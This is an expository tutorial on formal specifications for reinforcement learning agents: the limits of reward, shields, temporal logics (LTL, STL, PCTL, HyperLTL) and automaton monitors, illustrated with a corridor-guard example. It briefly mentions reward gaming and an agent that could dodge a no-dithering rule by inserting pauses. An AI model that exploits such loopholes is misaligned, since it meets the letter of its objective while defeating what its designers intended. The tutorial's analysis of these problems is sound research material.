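# Formal specifications for reinforcement learning agents: from safety constraints to believable play

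## Agents that learn from reward, and why reward alone does not specify behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. Engineers use this method when they cannot easily program the behaviour by hand, as with a robot learning to walk. It has produced agents that beat the best human players at Go and at many video games.

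A formal specification is a requirement on behaviour so precise that a computer can decide whether the behaviour meets it. The idea comes from work on circuits and software, where engineers want a proof that a program never locks up, or else an example of how it can. Researchers have brought it to reinforcement learning because requirements are hard to express as rewards. A designer may want a robot to deliver boxes without hitting anyone, or a game character to move like a person. The designer has to turn either wish into a numerical reward before the agent can learn from it, and that reward can leave out much of what the designer wanted.

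### A guard in a corridor

A guard walks a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and starts at cell 2. A coin lies at cell 3 and lava fills cell 4; landing on either ends the run. At each step the guard goes left, goes right or stays. A move carries it one cell with probability 0.9 and two cells with probability 0.1, so a move right from cell 2 usually reaches the coin and sometimes overshoots into the lava. A wall stops the guard at cell 0. Each action carries a penalty of 1. Later sections show how to write requirements for this guard in logic, enforce them during and after learning, and compute how likely a trained guard is to meet them. They then add requirements on how the guard walks and show how much performance it loses by meeting them.

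The corridor is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an environment defined by a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, here the five cells, and s₀ is the starting state. A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so P(3 | 2, right) = 0.9 and P(4 | 2, right) = 0.1. R(s, a) is the reward, here −1 for every action. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

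A *policy*, written π, is the learned rule by which the agent chooses its next action, possibly at random; π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a wider definition in which the choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. A policy is *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state, and memoryless policies are good enough for collecting reward in an MDP.

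A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, from start to end. The literature also uses "trajectory", "path" and "run" for much the same thing. One trace of the guard is 2, left, 1, right, 2, right, 3. The probability that a policy produces a trace is the product of the probabilities of each choice and each result. If the guard picks left or right with equal chance at cell 2 and always goes right at cell 1, the trace above has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.18.

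The *return* of a trace is the discounted sum of its rewards, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 1, the trace above has return −3. Reinforcement learning algorithms search for a policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G], which is the average return over all traces the policy can produce, weighted by their probability.

A guard that steps straight onto the coin and a guard that overshoots straight into the lava both have return −1, so this reward treats the two runs as equally good. A specification can distinguish them by using *labels*, which are yes-or-no facts about a state or action. A labelling function L gives each state the set of labels true there: L(3) = {coin}, L(4) = {lava}, and the empty set for the other cells. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a robot in an office building.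 The labels record which room the robot is in and whether the conference room is busy, which is enough to state that the robot must never enter the conference room during a meeting.

Given the labels, a specification φ defines a set of allowed traces. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a function that gives each trace a 1 if it satisfies φ and a 0 if it does not. The average of that function over a policy's traces is the probability that the policy satisfies φ. This probability differs from the expected return, and a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

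### Why a reward is only an indirect statement

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks, in some environments, no reward on states and actions conveys what the designer wants. The paper tests the reward hypothesis, a background assumption of the field, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. It separates the task that a designer, Alice, has in mind from the reward she then picks to get a learner, Bob, to do it. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, for example, "reach the goal as fast as possible" specifies only the best behaviour. It does not distinguish walking into the fire from waiting at the start, though Alice may well care which of these a half-trained Bob does.

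In practice, the reward also has to help the agent learn, which complicates its design. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot, whose designer must decide how to weigh a delivered box against a collision, when to give reward, and how much to give for partial progress. Some of these choices define the task and others are hints to help the agent learn, but a reader of the finished reward function cannot tell which are which.

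The larger trouble is that a single reward trades everything against everything. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard the trade is to set. The two lead authors did the work as interns at Ubisoft La Forge, a games company's research lab. They wanted a character that reaches a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The usual method is to subtract a penalty for each step on which the character breaks a rule:

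R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − w₁·[not looking] − w₂·[in lava] − w₃·[no energy]

Each bracket is 1 when the fact holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a fresh agent for every combination. With only the looking rule, all seven agents followed it, and many also navigated well. With the lava rule added, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that followed both rules and was still good at the task. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that followed every rule and was still good at the task.

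The formula shows why. A weight is the amount of reward the agent loses for breaking a rule, so one step in the lava is worthwhile whenever it gains the agent more than w₂ elsewhere. If the weight is low, the agent ignores the rule, and if it is high, the agent gives up on the goal. The 99% figure does not appear in the formula. The agent can reach it only as a side effect of the right weights, and the right weight for one rule changes when another rule is added. Some of the 343 failures may be failures of training, since Roy and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy as a neural network, has no guarantee of finding the best policy for a given reward. A finer grid might also have turned up a combination that works. But a designer who sees the character standing in lava cannot tell whether the reward or the learning is at fault.

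Better tuning does not entirely solve the problem. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that one reward can replace several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, and rank every policy in the same order as the designer would, only if the designer's ranking is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. The ordinary goal of strict priority (compare policies on safety, and look at speed only to break ties) is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases. Neither is another ordinary goal, a threshold, such as "get safety above this level, then go as fast as you like".

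A fair objection to this result is that a designer may only need the best policy to rank first, whatever the order of the rest. For any single memoryless policy that never randomises, a reward of 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for any other always achieves this. Skalse and Abate reply that training in a complex environment rarely reaches the best policy, so the order of the rest matters. One could add that a designer who can write down that reward already has the policy and does not need to learn it.

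A reward of this kind cannot express some requirements for the simpler reason that they concern how actions relate to each other. An example is the instruction always to go in the same direction. Suppose an agent comes to two junctions, reaching the second whichever way it turns at the first, and may turn either way as long as it does the same at both. Write l₁ and r₁ for the rewards of turning left and right at the first junction, and l₂ and r₂ for those at the second. The two consistent agents earn l₁ + l₂ and r₁ + r₂, and the two inconsistent ones earn l₁ + r₂ and r₁ + l₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the consistent agents cannot each earn more than both inconsistent ones. A reward that depended on the earlier turn would solve this, which is one reason to give agents a memory of each requirement's status.

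An agent that maximises expected return also ignores how much its returns vary. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably gets a return of 5 with one that gets 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, so an ordinary agent will prefer it, though many people would not. Even an enormous penalty for disaster does not amount to a ban. If entering lava carries a penalty of M and a risky shortcut adds g to the return, the agent will still prefer the shortcut whenever its chance of ending in lava is below g/M.

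*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) tested six well-known agents against 42 safety properties for 31 games on the Atari 2600, an early games console, by enumerating the traces each agent could produce from the game's varied starts. All six agents violated 24 of the properties. Agents broke even rules that need no foresight, such as "don't walk out of bounds". These agents are old, and newer ones would presumably do better. But the six were ranked by average score, and an agent can have an excellent average and still walk out of bounds in some runs. *Reward gaming*, where an agent collects reward through a loophole its designer overlooked, is a separate problem.

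### Safe reinforcement learning

A requirement that does not fit in the reward can be stated separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines *safe reinforcement learning* as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification in temporal logic, both during learning and when the agent later carries out the policy. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about when things happen. A safety specification requires that something bad never happens. "Optimal" now means best among the policies that meet the specification, so a policy that violates it is ruled out however much reward it earns.

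A self-driving car is one example. Engineers can write rules such as staying in lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit as formulas, because they are known in advance and are the same for everybody. Arriving quickly and driving smoothly are matters of the passenger's taste, which the car can learn from reward. This division is attractive, but it only works if someone can say beforehand which wishes are rules.

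The definition covers requirements *in use*, which constrain the finished policy, and requirements *during training*, which constrain every action the agent tries while learning. The second kind is much harder to meet, because a learner does not start out knowing what its actions do. A guard that has never moved right from cell 2 cannot know that one such move in ten ends in lava, and without help it will learn this only by falling in. The knowledge has to come from outside, for instance as a rough model of the corridor, which can be used to compute a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break the specification. Without a shield or something similar, there is no guarantee that the agent will meet the specification during training or in use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that penalties for unsafe actions do not provide this guarantee,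 even once the agent has stopped experimenting and chooses the actions it estimates to be best.

How much an agent's behaviour during training matters depends on where it trains. Alechina and Logan note in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* that an agent will try unsafe actions as it learns, which is fine in simulation but not in reality. A drone that learns outdoors needs guarantees about its behaviour both during and after training. A game character can burn a million times on the developer's computers at only the cost of electricity, so only the finished character has to behave properly. The exception is a character that keeps learning after release, because players see what it does as it learns.

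### Style specifications

Game characters also add requirements that are unrelated to harm. *Towards Human-Like RL* (Ho, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that scored well in Banana Collector, a simple 3D game about picking up bananas, but shook and spun as it moved, which human players found unsettling. The game's reward did not penalise spinning, so training did not discourage it. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with simulated robot hands. People who watched conventional agents could easily tell that they were not watching a human.

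A *style specification* describes how an agent should behave, rather than what harm it should avoid or what task it should achieve. For example, a designer might want a character not to spin on the spot. Given labels for turning and for changing position, the designer can make this exact, say as "never complete a full turn without leaving the spot", and a computer can then check any trace against it. The rule has the same form as a safety rule, but it is usually applied less strictly. People spin now and then, and Ho and colleagues found that an agent needs to shake a little to collect bananas effectively, so they kept the behaviour low by treating it as a cost, separate from the task reward, instead of forbidding it.

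"A character should not play every match alike" is also a style specification, but no single trace can violate it. A guard that takes the same walk whenever chance allows may look perfectly natural in one run, and the fault appears only across several. The requirement therefore applies to the policy, or at least to a collection of its traces, whereas the spinning rule applies to one trace at a time. Reward does not help here either. If a policy that mixes several actions at random earns the highest possible return, each of those actions must be equally good, and a policy that always picks the same one earns just as much. A reward on states and actions can therefore permit variety, but it cannot make variety the only optimal way to play.

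## The languages in which requirements are written

Temporal logics are the languages most used to specify the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents. Their formulas combine labels such as coin and lava using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and operators for time.

Rules about how the guard walks need two more labels, *left* and *right*, which mark the guard's latest action. The trace 2, left, 1, right, 2, right, 3 then gives the sequence of label sets ∅, {left}, {right}, {right, coin}. A temporal formula is true or false of such a sequence.

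### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one trace at a time, and in its standard form the trace is infinite. A run that ends on the coin or in the lava counts as infinite if its last label set repeats for ever. LTL has four main operators:

| Formula | Name | True at step t if | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at step t + 1 | X left: the guard first goes left |
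| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step t or at some later step | F coin: the guard reaches the coin |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step t and at every later step | G ¬lava: the guard never enters the lava |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j ≥ t, and φ at every step from t to j − 1 | ¬lava U coin: the guard reaches the coin and stays out of the lava before that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Next and until are the only temporal operators needed, since F φ is short for "true U φ" and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ.

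"Until" is stricter here than in English. A guard that waits in cell 2 for ever never touches lava, but it violates ¬lava U coin because coin never becomes true. The first condition must also hold at every step until the second becomes true. In an example from Goodall and colleagues, a trace labelled a at the first step, nothing at the second and b from then on violates a U b, because neither a nor b holds at the second step.

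Operators can also be nested, and then their order matters. G F b means that b is true infinitely often, while F G b means that b is always true from some step on. A trace in which b alternates between true and false satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Manganaris and colleagues use G F for their office robot, which has to visit each of two offices infinitely often.

A simple style rule for the guard is that it should not turn straight back on itself:

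G(left → ¬X right) ∧ G(right → ¬X left)

The trace 2, left, 1, right, 2, right, 3 violates this *no-reversal rule* because a right directly follows a left. The formula permits the guard to go left, stay for a step and then go right. The designer may want this, since people often pause before they turn round, but the formula must either permit or forbid it.

### Safety and liveness

A *bad prefix* of a requirement is a finite beginning of a trace whose every continuation violates the requirement. A requirement is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. G ¬lava is a safety property, and 2, right, 4 is one of its bad prefixes. A *liveness property* has no bad prefixes. F coin is a liveness property, since it can still be satisfied however long the guard has gone without reaching a coin.

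The definition considers every continuation of the label sequence, including those the environment rules out. A guard in the lava will never reach the coin, because its run is over. Yet 2, right, 4 is not a bad prefix of F coin, because a sequence of labels can contain lava first and coin later. Determining whether the corridor can produce that sequence requires a model of the corridor.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. A guard can violate ¬lava U coin by falling into the lava before reaching the coin, which can be detected after finitely many steps, or by waiting forever, which can't. Goodall and colleagues give a *safety fragment* of LTL, whose formulas use only labels, negated labels, "and", "or", next and always. Every formula in it is a safety property, and a finite automaton can detect a violation as soon as it happens. Whether a formula belongs to the fragment depends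 on how it is written, so ¬F lava is excluded even though it means the same as G ¬lava, which is included.

A game designer can write the no-reversal rule within the fragment by rewriting "implies" with "or" and moving the negation inside "next", so that its first half becomes G(¬left ∨ X ¬right). The rule is therefore formally a safety property, even though breaking it harms nobody. Adding a deadline also turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the coin within two steps" is coin ∨ X coin ∨ X X coin, which an observer can refute after two steps. Most of what a game designer would call a goal probably has such a deadline, because a match has to end.

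### Traces that end

Training runs are finite, so many researchers use *LTL over finite traces* (LTLf). In LTLf, "always" means "at every step of the trace", and "eventually" means "by the last step". A guard that has not reached the coin by the end of the trace has violated F coin, even if it might have got there later.

In LTLf, X φ requires that a next step exists and that φ is true there, so X φ is always false at the last step. Suppose a designer writes half of the no-reversal rule as G(right → X ¬left). The guard always reaches the coin by going right, so right is true at the last step and the formula is false on every successful run. G(right → ¬X left) gives the intended result, because ¬X left is false only if a next step exists and the guard goes left there. The two formulas are equivalent over infinite traces. LTLf also has a *weak next* operator, defined as ¬X ¬φ, which is true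 if there is no next step or if φ is true at the next step.

### First-order formulas in place of labels

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the labels. In a corridor of five cells that is trivial. For a robot with continuous coordinates, an engineer has to write a piece of code for each label, and a mistake in that code changes the requirement without changing the formula. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, replace labels with first-order formulas, which can contain variables, arithmetic, quantifiers such as "for every", and lookups in a database. Their warehouse robot has picked up the right box if

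(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ id = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

and a general-purpose solver, a program that decides whether such a formula is true, evaluates the condition at each step. For a new task in the same environment the engineer writes a new formula and no new code.

The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any trace satisfies it. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the *lookahead* operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. The remaining logic translates into ordinary LTLf, provided that the underlying arithmetic is decidable. They argue that lookahead is neither natural nor useful for specifying rewards. That seems right for tasks such as "reach A, then B, and stay out of this area". It is less clear for style, where rules such as "never turn by more than ten degrees in one step" compare a value with its successor.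 A designer can still state such rules without lookahead, but only by storing the previous heading as part of the state.

Olivieri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in an empty car park, with four tasks and 20 training runs for each method. A standard learner, rewarded only when it satisfied the formula, failed completely on the harder tasks. Only one method succeeded on the hardest task. It added two kinds of artificial experience to the training data: past steps replayed as if the agent had been at a different stage of the task, and failed runs treated as if their end point had been the goal.

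### Signal temporal logic and robustness

An LTL formula for avoiding lava has the same truth value whether a guard skirts the lava or keeps well away. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) also assigns each formula a number, its *robustness* ρ, which measures the degree to which it is satisfied. STL's basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as in d ≥ c, and its operators carry time intervals, so that F[a,b] φ means "φ is true at some time between a and b from now". Robustness is defined recursively. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives the rules for formulas without intervals; adding an interval only restricts which steps enter the minimum or maximum.

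- For d ≥ c, ρ is the margin d − c.
- For ¬φ, ρ is the robustness of φ with its sign reversed.
- For φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For G φ, ρ is the minimum of φ's robustness over the steps concerned.
- For F φ, ρ is the maximum.
- For φ U ψ, take each step j in turn, find the smaller of ψ's robustness at j and φ's lowest robustness before j, and keep the best result.

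A negative value means that the trace violates the formula.

Let d be the guard's distance from the lava in cells. Suppose it walks to the far wall and back to the coin:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| d − 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| d − 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

"Never enter the lava" is written G(d ≥ 0.5), and its robustness is 0.5, the lowest number in the fourth row. "At some point get well away from the lava" is written F(d ≥ 2.5), and its robustness is 1.5, the highest number in the last row. Requiring both gives a robustness of 0.5, the smaller of the two values. Adding a time window to the second requirement, F[4,5](d ≥ 2.5), lowers its robustness to −0.5, because the guard is on its way back by then. If a guard overshoots from cell 2 straight into the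 lava, its distances are 2 and 0, and the robustness of the first requirement is −0.5.

Such a number is useful in training because the learner can use it to rank failures by how close they came to meeting the requirement. But the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a guard that comes close to the lava once scores the same as one that stays equally close for the whole run. And when a formula combines different quantities, such as a distance in cells and a turning speed in degrees, the minimum compares values in different units. Someone has to choose a scale, which resembles choosing reward weights, a step STL might have seemed to avoid.

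Requirements that use "eventually" cause another difficulty. So and colleagues describe a system with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent can move to either at any step and has to reach 1 eventually. Staying in state 0 for another step doesn't lower the best score the agent can still attain. An agent that always picks an action with the highest attainable score may therefore stay there for ever, even though no single step is a mistake. So and colleagues fix this with a timer set to the shortest deadline that still allows the best score.

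### Probabilistic computation tree logic

LTL and STL formulas describe individual traces. When the guard can slip, a designer may care more about the probability of a good trace. *Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) has an operator P≥p[ψ], which is true at a state if runs that start there satisfy ψ with probability at least p. Here ψ can be a next, an until or an until with a step limit, or one of the usual abbreviations for eventually and always. *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications* (Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues, 2015) uses PCTL for a program that switches the lights in an empty house so that it looks lived in. The PCTL formulas limit the probability that power consumption exceeds a set level.

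A *direct guard* always goes right. From cell 2, it reaches the coin with probability 0.9 and the lava otherwise, so it satisfies P≥0.9[F coin] but not P≥0.95[F coin]. From cell 1, it jumps straight to the coin with probability 0.1 and reaches it through cell 2 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, for a total of 0.91.

PCTL requires each temporal operator to sit directly under a P, which limits what designers can express. If the model's states record the latest action, a designer can write that, with probability 1, the guard never moves right immediately after moving left, as P≥1[G(left → P≥1[X ¬right])]. But "in at least 95% of runs, the guard never does this" would need an X under a G with no P in between, which PCTL doesn't allow. For such cases, Goodall and colleagues put the threshold on a whole LTL formula, as Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk.

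### Four forms of requirement

The same wish can take four forms, and they are easy to confuse because the English is often identical.

The strictest form of requirement is a condition on every trace the policy can produce. The direct guard fails "never enter the lava" in this form because one of its two traces ends in the lava.

A probability threshold, which lets the condition fail with probability at most ε, is weaker than requiring the condition on every trace. With ε = 0.1, the direct guard passes. With ε = 0, the two requirements are equivalent, at least for finite runs, where each trace has a positive probability.

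A limit on an average counts events instead of runs. If the designer allows an average of one reversal per run, a guard that turns back once in every run meets the limit, and so does one that turns back ten times in one run out of ten. The second guard completes 90% of its runs without a reversal, and an observer would hardly take the two for the same character. Goodall and colleagues write that limits of this kind "control an expectation, not every trajectory". They also warn about discounting. If each step reduces the weight of later violations by a tenth, a violation at step 50 counts for about 0.005, so a policy can satisfy the limit by delaying its violations. A limit on the average is equivalent to a probability threshold when the cost is 1 for a run that breaks the rule, however often it does so, and 0 for any other.

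Other requirements, such as variety, concern the whole distribution of traces. One such rule is that no single trace may have a probability above one half. The direct guard breaks this rule because it produces the trace 2, right, 3 with probability 0.9. A *wavering guard* goes left or right with equal chance at cell 2 and always right at cells 0 and 1. Its most likely trace is also 2, right, 3, but with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it obeys the rule. Since both guards can produce this trace, an inspector who sees it once cannot tell which guard made it. Ten such runs in a row would be strong evidence for the direct guard, which produces them with probability 0.35, while the wavering guard does so about once in 2,900 attempts. But that is a statistical judgement about a policy, and its certainty depends on the number of runs.

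The requirement that a character play like a human has the same form. If people take the long way round in four matches out of ten, a character that takes it in every match does not play like them, even though a person could have played any one of those matches. Control improvisation, which Akkaya and colleagues used for their lights, includes a requirement of this form, an upper limit on the probability of any one sequence.

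### Hyperproperties

Computer security has long dealt with requirements that compare traces. To check that a program leaks no secrets, one must compare runs that differ only in the secret and see whether they look the same from outside. Examining a single run is not enough. Requirements of this type are called *hyperproperties*. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) defines a hyperproperty as a set of permitted sets of behaviours, whereas an ordinary property is a set of permitted behaviours.

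LTL refers to one trace at a time and cannot express most of them. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which puts "for every trace" (∀) and "for some trace" (∃) in front of an LTL formula and marks each label with the trace it belongs to. A modest demand for variety then reads

∀τ ∃τ′ F ¬(left_τ ↔ left_τ′)

that is, for every run there is another possible run in which the guard's leftward moves differ at some step. The direct guard violates this, because it never goes left. The wavering guard satisfies it. Unfortunately, so does a guard that goes left at cell 2 once in a million runs. HyperLTL's quantifiers concern which traces are possible, and a requirement about how often they occur needs probabilities as well.

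Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) brought HyperLTL into multi-agent reinforcement learning with *HypRL*. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move on a small grid. The medic must reach two victims, stay near the firefighter, and not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has been there. With hand-set rewards (50 for a fire put out, 10 for a rescue, −100 for a broken rule), the firefighter takes the route that suits it best, and the medic paces back and forth to stay in range. Hsu and colleagues instead specify that for every path of the firefighter, there is some path of the medic that meets all the conditions. They turn the formula's robustness into a reward and train both agents on it jointly.

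### What each language can express

Abel and colleagues consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces. They prove that, for each type, reward cannot capture every task. Turning the same way at two junctions is a task of the first type.

A designer can use an algorithm by Abel and colleagues to check whether a reward can express a given task in a finite environment. The algorithm either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, it solves linear inequalities that require each of them to earn more than any policy that differs from one of them in a single action. In tests on random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, nearly every setting produced some tasks that no reward could express, and there were more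 of them when the acceptable policies had less in common. A further theorem, relevant to games with many levels, shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) disputes how much follows from the theorem. In one counterexample, the designer prefers one of two policies that behave identically because they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. It is hard to see why any language should have to express that preference. Later work by Abel and colleagues showed that another counterexample disappears once the state includes more information. The theorem therefore limits what reward can express over a *given* set of states. It does not rule out adding memory to the state, which is what the no-reversal rule needs.

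Logic cannot express every objective either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, in all 289 ordered pairs. It defines one formalism as covering another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. LTL ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy a formula. Neither LTL nor ordinary reward covers the other.

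In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces exactly one trace, which either satisfies an LTL formula or does not. The formula therefore sorts such policies into only two classes, so it cannot rank a policy that reaches the coin quickly above one that reaches it slowly, and both above one that never reaches it. A reward of −1 per step can produce this ranking if the penalty for never arriving is large enough.

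Conversely, LTL can separate policies that are almost the same. Suppose a guard stays in cell 2 but has a small probability δ of going left at each step. The guard will eventually go left with probability 1 if δ is above 0, and with probability 0 if δ is 0. Discounted reward changes smoothly instead. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for the first move left is worth about 0.09 to a guard with δ = 0.001, and this value approaches 0 as δ does.

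Subramani and colleagues also prove that scoring individual traces and averaging over runs cannot express a requirement that a probability reach a threshold, with indifference to how far it exceeds it. If satisfying traces score higher, a policy that produces them 99% of the time gets a higher average than one that does so 90% of the time, even where the designer would accept either. When time and states are discrete, STL can express exactly the same requirements as LTL. In the corridor, STL adds only the margin, since a time window abbreviates a string of next operators.

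Other comparisons order the languages differently. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks LTL above reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, because reward machines cannot specify infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues find that each can express something the other cannot. These findings are compatible because the first concerns which sets of traces a language can define, while the second concerns which rankings of policies it can produce, and those depend on the numerical rewards. Manganaris and colleagues note that automata over infinite traces are strictly more expressive than LTL. A standard example of a property that these automata can express and LTL cannot is "the guard is in cell 2 at every even-numbered step", with no constraint on the odd steps.

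Of the 17 formalisms, *regularised* reinforcement learning is the most relevant to variety. It adds to the reward a term that depends on the policy's own action probabilities, so a designer can use it to reward the guard directly for being unpredictable. No reward on states and actions alone can do this. More general objectives can depend on the entire distribution of traces. Subramani and colleagues study only memoryless policies, and prove that for these any such numerical objective is equivalent to some function of several expected returns, with one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. The corridor would need 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 reward functions, and a game with 10,000 states and three actions would need 300 million.

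## Turning a formula into a monitor and a reward

A reward on cells and actions cannot express the no-reversal rule, because the guard's previous action is not part of the state. A *monitor* supplies that information. It is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, that updates its state from the labels after each action. The monitor's state records the specification's current status, so a learner that observes it along with the guard's cell needs no other history.

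### From formula to automaton

We can build a monitor by rewriting the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The formula ¬lava U coin stays the same while the guard has reached neither, becomes "true" once the guard reaches the coin, and becomes "false" if the guard enters the lava first. These three formulas are the monitor's states. "Reach the coin within two steps", or coin ∨ X coin ∨ X X coin, shrinks after each step without the coin, first to coin ∨ X coin, then to coin, and finally to "false".

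"Never in the lava", G ¬lava, leaves only two possibilities, the formula itself and "false". Its monitor therefore has two states:

| Monitor state | Next state if no lava | Next state if lava |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | violated |
| violated | violated | violated |

### A monitor for changes of direction

The no-reversal rule forbids even a single change of direction, which is probably too strict for a guard that should look natural. A looser rule allows at most one reversal in any four consecutive actions. A reversal here is a left move and a right move, in either order, with nothing but stays between them, so it still counts if the guard pauses between the two moves.

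The rule forbids left-right-left, left-right-right-left, left-stay-right-left, left-right-stay-left and the mirror image of each. In LTL, the first ban is G ¬(left ∧ X right ∧ X X left), and the whole rule joins eight such formulas with "and". The monitor has to store the previous three actions to detect whether a new action completes a forbidden pattern. Each can be left, right or stay, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 memory states. The memory starts as three stays, since a stay cannot create a reversal.

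Here the guard goes left from cell 2, pauses, comes back and turns round again:

| Action | Stored actions beforehand, oldest first | Reversals in the last four actions | Cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | stay, stay, stay | 0 | 1 |
| stay | stay, stay, left | 0 | 1 |
| right | stay, left, stay | 1 | 2 |
| left | left, stay, right | 2 (violation) | 1 |

A designer can merge many of the 27 states. For instance, "left, stay, stay" is equivalent to "stay, stay, stay", because the "left" drops out of the window before two more reversals can follow it. If monitoring stops at the first violation, merging leaves 11 states plus one for "violated".

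*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar monitor. Its "no-dithering" rule forbids moving left, right, left, right in direct succession, or the reverse. As written, the rule resets if the agent pauses partway through the sequence, so an agent could dither forever by adding pauses.

### Pairing the monitor with the environment

The *product MDP* combines the environment and the monitor. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the environment state and q the monitor state. If δ is the monitor's transition rule and L(a, s′) the set of labels after action a leads to s′, then

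P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment still changes at random, and the monitor updates deterministically. If two histories end in the same pair of environment state and monitor state, they have the same possible futures with the same probabilities, and the same continuations break the rule. The best action therefore depends only on that pair.

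In the table above, the guard is in cell 2 both at the start and after its third action. Going left is harmless the first time but breaks the rule the second. A policy that observes only the cell must choose the same way both times, while a policy on pairs can choose differently. The policy on pairs is memoryless in the product, but in the corridor it has a small, fixed memory.

With five cells and 27 memory states, the product has at most 135 states. The guard acts in only 81 of them, because a run ends at cells 3 and 4. The lava monitor adds no reachable states in this corridor. It is in its "violated" state exactly when the agent is in cell 4, so only five of the ten possible pairs of cell and monitor state can occur.

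Quint and colleagues tested whether observing the monitor's state helps a neural network. They trained agents on 12 simulated robot tasks to do a job while limiting contact with hazards. Some agents observed the state of a monitor that tracked the distance to the nearest hazard, and others did not. The agents that observed it had fewer violations in 9 tasks and a higher return in 7. They did better on both in only 4, so the extra input often reduced violations but made the agents worse at the job.

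### Payment on accepting states

Some formulas never shrink, such as one that requires an office robot to visit a room infinitely often, because the whole requirement remains after any finite trace. A *Büchi automaton* handles such formulas by marking some of its states as accepting. A trace satisfies the formula if it takes the automaton through accepting states infinitely often.

The formula F G ¬left, meaning "from some step on, the guard never goes left", causes another difficulty. No automaton can determine from the labels so far whether the guard will go left again, and no deterministic Büchi automaton expresses the formula. A *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton* (LDBA) can express it with two parts. Anything may happen in the first part, and the automaton can jump at any moment to the second, where a single left means failure. *PlatoLTL* (2026) explains that this type of automaton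 suits MDPs because it confines all guessing to such jumps. The agent makes the guess by choosing the jump as an extra action.

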